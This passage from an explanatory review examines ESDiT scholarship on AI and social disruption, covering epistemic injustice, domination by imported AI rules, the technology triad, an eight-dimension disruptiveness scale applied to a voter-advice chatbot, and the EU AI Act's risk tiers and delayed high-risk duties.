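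In the ESDiT-funded article *Socially disruptive technologies and epistemic injustice*, Hopster (2024) connects this idea to conceptual disruption. Writers on both subjects had discussed conceptual gaps but had mostly overlooked each other's work. Hopster argues that conceptual overlaps and misalignments, like gaps, can marginalise people.

Gaps, overlaps and misalignments could all arise at the benefits office. The claimant may feel that the agency suspects her only because she resembles people who cheated, but have no accepted name for that complaint, which is a gap. There is an overlap if a missing form counts both as an honest mistake and as a sign of fraud, and the official's choice of label decides whether she gets paid. A misalignment may occur if the agency calls the score objective on the grounds that no official's opinion goes into it, even though the model learned from past officials'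 suspicions.

Hopster adds that technology can mediate the resources people use to interpret their experience, and can increase them for some groups while reducing them for others. For instance, a chatbot might help a fluent claimant write a strong appeal but misinterpret what another writes in a minority language.

But better concepts will not always help. The claimant may have all the concepts she needs to say that her income figure is wrong, and the official may still trust the computer's figure over her word. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that epistemic injustice depends on power asymmetries and systemic inequalities, so tackling it means dealing with power in how medical AI is developed and used. The same seems true of benefits, where a tribunal that can overrule the agency would probably help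 the claimant more than a new concept would.

### Disorientation and the means to cope

Anderson and colleagues make inequality part of the ethics of disruption in general. Their revised definition is meant to identify technologies that need ethical scrutiny because they are disruptive, such as deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control. They emphasise that these technologies strain people's normative orientation (roughly, their sense of which norms apply) and their ability to coordinate joint action. The earlier textbook had already mentioned normative disorientation, but they also stress that the resources for coping may be unequally distributed.

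On this view, disruption is a burden, so it always counts somewhat against a technology, even one that eventually brings moral progress. Birth control, for example, upset expectations about sex, marriage and work, and women without money or a sympathetic doctor presumably found the change harder to manage, yet few people would want to reverse it. This view improves on Hopster's earlier criterion of ethical reflection because it focuses on what the affected people have lost.

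*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from evolutionary biology. Organisms can alter their surroundings, move elsewhere or adjust themselves. People facing a disruptive technology also have to adapt, but some have more of the necessary abilities and resources than others, so disruption both reflects and sustains inequality. In the benefits case, a landlords' association might lobby the city to change the score, and a family with savings could do without the benefit. The claimant can do little but adjust, perhaps by no longer claiming money she is entitled to.

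However, the fraud score disorients hardly anyone. The claimant gets paid, officials know what to do, and the city carries on as before. If Maas is right, the score still makes the claimant unfree. The systems Maas calls seemingly innocent are thus among the least likely to count as socially disruptive, and a programme that chose its subjects by disruptiveness alone could overlook them. ESDiT would need to treat domination, or something like it, as a separate reason for concern.

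### Imported systems and imported rules

In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an ESDiT article, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) apply the concepts of domination and epistemic injustice to relations between countries. They start from the fact that most AI systems and most influential AI rules come from the United States, China and the EU. Countries in the global South usually have to import both.

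Gwagwa and Mollema see two wrongs in this. The first is cultural imposition, as when a chatbot trained mainly on the Western internet brings assumptions about gender or individual success into places with other traditions. The second is hermeneutical injustice, as when a system fails to recognise indigenous concepts or the nuances of a local language. They argue that together these wrongs lead to three forms of domination. Providers fix in advance how people can use their systems, including to take part in public debate. Foreign systems become unavoidable because local ones cost too much to develop. And local ways of thinking become so difficult to use that people may eventually lose them.

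The first form fits the republican model fairly well, since a provider can change its product without consulting users in Nairobi. The other two are harder to fit. Gwagwa and Mollema follow Pettit in distinguishing deliberate restrictions on people's choices from accidental ones, and they count the effects of market prices as accidental. But if nobody controls those prices, nobody holds the power that is supposed to constitute domination, even though the effects may still be unjust.

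Gwagwa and Mollema's treatment of European law is more persuasive. Companies around the world follow EU rules to sell in Europe, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect. Gwagwa and Mollema accept that these rules can do good, but object that the countries importing them had no part in making them. This is the republican complaint about the kind master, and better rules would not answer it.

Gwagwa and Mollema propose two principles for the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for digital cooperation. The first is consensus on which benefits and harms matter, with views from the global South counting in their own right. For example, some communities may want data rights that belong to groups as well as individuals. The second is consensus on procedures and essential standards, broad enough for regions to adapt. The first has to come before the second because governments cannot set standards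 for harms they have not recognised. Gwagwa and Mollema also want the UN to regulate, not just facilitate. UN member states adopted the Compact in September 2024, shortly before the article appeared, so the principles can now be used to judge it.

Consensus among governments is an imperfect remedy for domination. Any great power can refuse to agree, and a government that speaks for local values abroad may be suppressing its critics at home. Gwagwa and Mollema see the second danger and rely on human rights and a shared safety framework to contain it. But they also say that once AI rules are agreed, people should judge them by their legal validity and not subject them to normative inquiry. This is hard to reconcile with their republican premises, because a rule that African governments helped to write in 2024 may work badly by 2030, and the people living under it would then need some way to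 have it reconsidered.

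## From disrupted concepts to AI governance

Lawmakers may need to reconsider a rule because technology has changed or because people have changed their minds about what the rule is for. In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) propose studying both kinds of change together. Maas here is Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, not Jonne Maas, who wrote the dissertation on domination.

### How values, technology and law change each other

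Hopster and Maas call a problem first-order if people can deal with it using existing norms. For example, lawyers can ask how the laws of war apply to a weapon that selects its own targets. A second-order problem casts doubt on the norms themselves, as when the laws of war presuppose that someone is responsible for what the weapon does, but nobody seems to be.

Ethicists and lawyers both study second-order problems, but mostly separately. Ethicists look at how technology and morality shape each other. A standard example is the contraceptive pill, which activists promoted for social reasons and which changed sexual morals far more than they expected. Lawyers ask whether to apply an old rule to a new technology, extend the rule, or write a new one.

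Matthijs Maas had already worked on the legal half of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, by Liu, Maas and colleagues, criticised lawmakers for responding to AI one alarming application at a time. In 2019, for instance, Virginia banned deepfakes in non-consensual pornography, but the ban did not cover other uses of the same technology, such as fake text in political campaigns.

The triad adds indirect effects. A technology can change the law, and the new law can then change what people value. It can also change people's values first, so that an existing law loses its original purpose. To apply the model, a researcher picks a case of second-order disruption, compares what ethicists and lawyers would each say about it, and looks for effects that cross from one field to the other.

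### Privacy and the GDPR

Hopster and Maas's historical case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Their account has roughly these links:

1. Digital technology let companies collect and track far more personal data.
2. Under this pressure, the idea of privacy as secrecy lost some of its appeal.
3. The same practices created a legal problem, because the EU's existing directive dated from 1995.
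4. In 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the GDPR, which lawmakers intended to preserve privacy as a core value.
5. In practice, the GDPR often protects the appropriate flow of information more than secrecy.
6. The law therefore redirected the change in values that technology had started.

Appropriate flow is different from secrecy. For example, a patient whose hospital sends her scan to a specialist has not kept it secret, but she can still object if the specialist sells it to an insurer. An ethicist who ignored the law might have predicted that Europeans would stop caring about privacy, while a lawyer might have missed that the new law protected a somewhat different kind of privacy if he had not also considered values.

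The last link makes this a case for the triad, but it has the least support. Hopster and Maas do not show that Europeans thought about privacy differently after 2016, or that the GDPR caused any change. The 1995 directive already limited the reuse of data for new purposes, so European law may have protected appropriate flow before most of these digital markets existed. A comparison with the United States, which had no equivalent federal law in 2016, would be a better test. Hopster and Maas describe their cases as indicative and incomplete, which seems right.

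### Generative AI

Their other case, from 2023, concerns the possible future effects of chatbots and image generators, which were then spreading quickly. If anyone can produce pictures in an artist's style, people may come to value creativity differently, which could reopen the question of what copyright is for. Workers who use a language model are blamed for bad text but get less credit for good text. If they can no longer take credit for much of their work, lawmakers may have to reconsider employment law.

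Law could also affect values. Some regulators want to "democratise" AI by widening access to it, but easy access also makes AI easy to misuse, so people may start to disagree about what democratisation means and whether it is a good goal. The word is already used loosely here, because access to a chatbot gives people little say over how its maker runs it.

Hopster and Maas recommend public or expert debate about the purpose of regulating generative AI, and attention to how responsibility is shared among companies in the supply chain. They also noted that chatbots were straining the draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems by use, because a chatbot's maker cannot foresee every use. Lawmakers responded to this. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. But the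 strain was a direct effect of technology on law, which lawyers could see without the triad.

The indirect effects are harder to check, because Hopster and Maas mostly say that they may happen. The triad is therefore more useful for reminding readers to look for such effects than for predicting them. It also leaves out money and political power, which affect all three corners. Hopster and Maas accept that one could add other domains, but worry that a more complex model would be less practical.

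### The AI Act and soft impacts

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. It permits high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets public benefits, but imposes requirements such as risk assessment and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, so a chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level and face no new duties.

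Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, support this approach but think it needs supplementing. They rely on a distinction between hard and soft impacts, which philosophers developed to criticize conventional technology assessment. Hard impacts, such as pollution or injuries, are usually measurable, clearly harmful and directly caused by the technology. Soft impacts are changes in values, norms, practices and concepts. Smartphones, for example, helped change how quickly people are expected to answer messages. It is hard to measure that change, or to say how much of it the phones caused or whether it was bad.

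Marchiori and colleagues think a disruption can be good or bad, and that regulation is only one possible response. For instance, generative AI unsettles the idea of authorship, which they think calls for a debate about norms. Other disruptions may call for new non-legal institutions, and a few may be so extreme that societies should avoid them.

### Eight dimensions

Marchiori and colleagues propose assessing a technology along eight dimensions, adapted from Hopster's earlier criteria:

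| Dimension | What an assessor considers |
|---|---|
| Depth | How far the technology affects deeply held beliefs, concepts, values, norms, institutions and basic human capacities |
| Breadth | How many areas of society it affects, and how varied they are |
| Valence | The positive and negative feelings it provokes |
| Ethical significance | How far it raises direct moral concerns |
| Uncertainty | How much people don't know about its effects, and how unsettled the norms for judging them are |
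| Pace | How fast the change comes, and so how urgently society must respond |
| Irreversibility | How likely the effects are to last and become locked in |
| Differential impact | How differently it affects different groups, within and across societies |

Marchiori and colleagues illustrate the method with three AI applications. Recruitment scores high on five dimensions, medium on one and low on two. Their text gives social scoring seven high scores, one medium and one low, which adds up to nine ratings for eight dimensions. Assessment in higher education scores moderately on several dimensions. They conclude that the method helps explain why the EU regulates social scoring more strictly than recruitment, and that AI in higher education deserves more attention. They call the figures speculative, so the counting error matters less than it would in a real assessment.

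### A chatbot that advises voters

The ratings in this example are invented. A chatbot asks voters about their political views, recommends a party and answers questions about its programme. An assessor rates it high on depth, because voters hand over part of their political judgement, and high on ethical significance, because a biased recommendation could distort an election. Uncertainty is also high, since experiments have produced conflicting results on how far chatbots change minds. Pace is medium because the chatbot could spread within one campaign, and differential impact is medium because voters who follow politics least might rely on it most. Breadth is low because the chatbot affects little outside elections, valence is low because it arouses no strong feelings, and irreversibility is low because voters can ignore it next time.

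The chatbot has three high scores, two medium and three low. Counting these as 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2, or medium. But Marchiori and colleagues also say that severe disruption on one dimension is enough to make a system severely disruptive. If a high score means severe disruption, an assessor could rate the chatbot moderately or severely disruptive, depending on which rule they use.

Another assessor might see the chatbot as a faster version of a newspaper's voting guide and lower the score for depth. A third might think that voters who rely on it will gradually lose the ability to compare parties for themselves, and raise the score for irreversibility. Marchiori and colleagues do not specify who should do the rating, though that choice could easily decide the result. A party the chatbot rarely recommends will probably find it more disruptive than a party it often recommends.

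The exercise does have some value. Researchers could explore the disagreement about irreversibility by testing whether people who have used the chatbot in one election find it harder to choose without it in the next.

### Problems with counting

Since one severe dimension is enough, recruitment and social scoring both count as severely disruptive. To explain why social scoring needs stricter rules, Marchiori and colleagues compare the number of high scores, which is seven for social scoring and five for recruitment. Counting this way treats every dimension as equally important, although Hopster had earlier made depth the core criterion. It also risks counting the same problem twice, since they note that deep disruptions may cause moral uncertainty, and one change can then raise both scores.

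A high count also doesn't show whether a technology is harmful, since the contraceptive pill would probably have scored high too. Social scoring deserves a ban because its effects are bad, and the scale cannot establish that because it doesn't distinguish good disruption from bad. Marchiori and colleagues describe social scoring and recruitment as "undesirably" disruptive, but that judgement does not come from the scores.

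They reply to some of these worries in advance, saying that a real assessment would need both qualitative and quantitative research and offering the dimensions as "a defeasible starting point" rather than a fixed classification. They also accept that the dimensions overlap, but consider this harmless because the list is only meant to structure an analysis. This defends the list well as a set of questions, but gives weaker support to their claim that the approach is "more finely calibrated" than the AI Act's, because calibration requires scores that mean the same thing across cases.

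### What the Act already covers

Marchiori and colleagues chose higher education because they thought the Act laid down no compulsory rules for it, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating learning outcomes at educational institutions "at all levels". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to AI grading that counts towards a final mark, but not to tutoring systems that only give feedback. A better example would therefore be an AI tutor that changes how students learn to write without grading them.

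The contrast between risk and soft impacts is also less sharp than it seems. Marchiori and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's preamble counts immaterial harm, including psychological and societal harm. In a footnote, they concede that regulating soft impacts is sometimes feasible, particularly when these lead to discernible harms, such as discrimination in hiring, or significantly affect fundamental rights and democratic stability. They still think that ethical oversight bodies, public deliberation and institutional changes will often work better. But the cases where they accept that regulation is feasible include much of what ESDiT's political philosophers worry about, since most of their examples concern rights or democracy.

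The voter chatbot is an example. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if their providers intend them to influence elections or how people vote. According to the European Commission's draft, this includes chatbots that parties use to win support and applications that match voters with parties, but not a neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the draft isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. National regulators will probably still follow the Commission's reading.

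This classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, not on what it does. A general-purpose chatbot whose provider never mentions elections would therefore seem to fall outside it, even if a million voters asked it which party to support. The list of high-risk uses is also exhaustive, so these duties don't apply to an unlisted harmful use until the Commission adds it. Here the proposal by Marchiori and colleagues does add something, because assessors would look at how people's habits and institutions were changing, whatever the provider had intended.

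A system can also be high-risk under the Act without being disruptive. An AI safety component in a gas network, for example, is high-risk because a failure could kill people, but it hardly changes anyone's values. Marchiori and colleagues accept this and present their approach as a complement to the Act. They add that the same technology may disrupt a well-prepared society less, which fits the earlier point that people have unequal resources for coping.

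### Postponed duties and policy uptake

Duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education, employment and voting advice, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies were to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

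The Omnibus suspended only part of the Act. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Most other rules have applied since August 2026. But in any election before December 2027, a party can use a persuasive chatbot without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although the chatbot must still tell voters it is a machine. The benefits claimant with the secret fraud score must also wait for whatever protection those requirements offer.

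During the delay, more depends on public debate and other non-legal measures, but there is little sign that policymakers have taken up ESDiT's methods. Neither Hopster and Maas nor Marchiori and colleagues name a regulator that has used their methods. The programme's Impact Committee has organised a workshop with practitioners, *Co-creating Approaches to the Responsible Use of Emerging Disruptive Technologies*. It invited Giulia Bössenecker, an AI adviser to the Dutch government, and Thomas Boeschoten, who leads data and innovation at the media company DPG Media, to present problems from their work. The plan was for ESDiT scholars to respond and for small groups then to look for practical solutions. The committee hoped that such meetings would lead to guidelines or instruments, but ESDiT's description of the event does not mention any that resulted.
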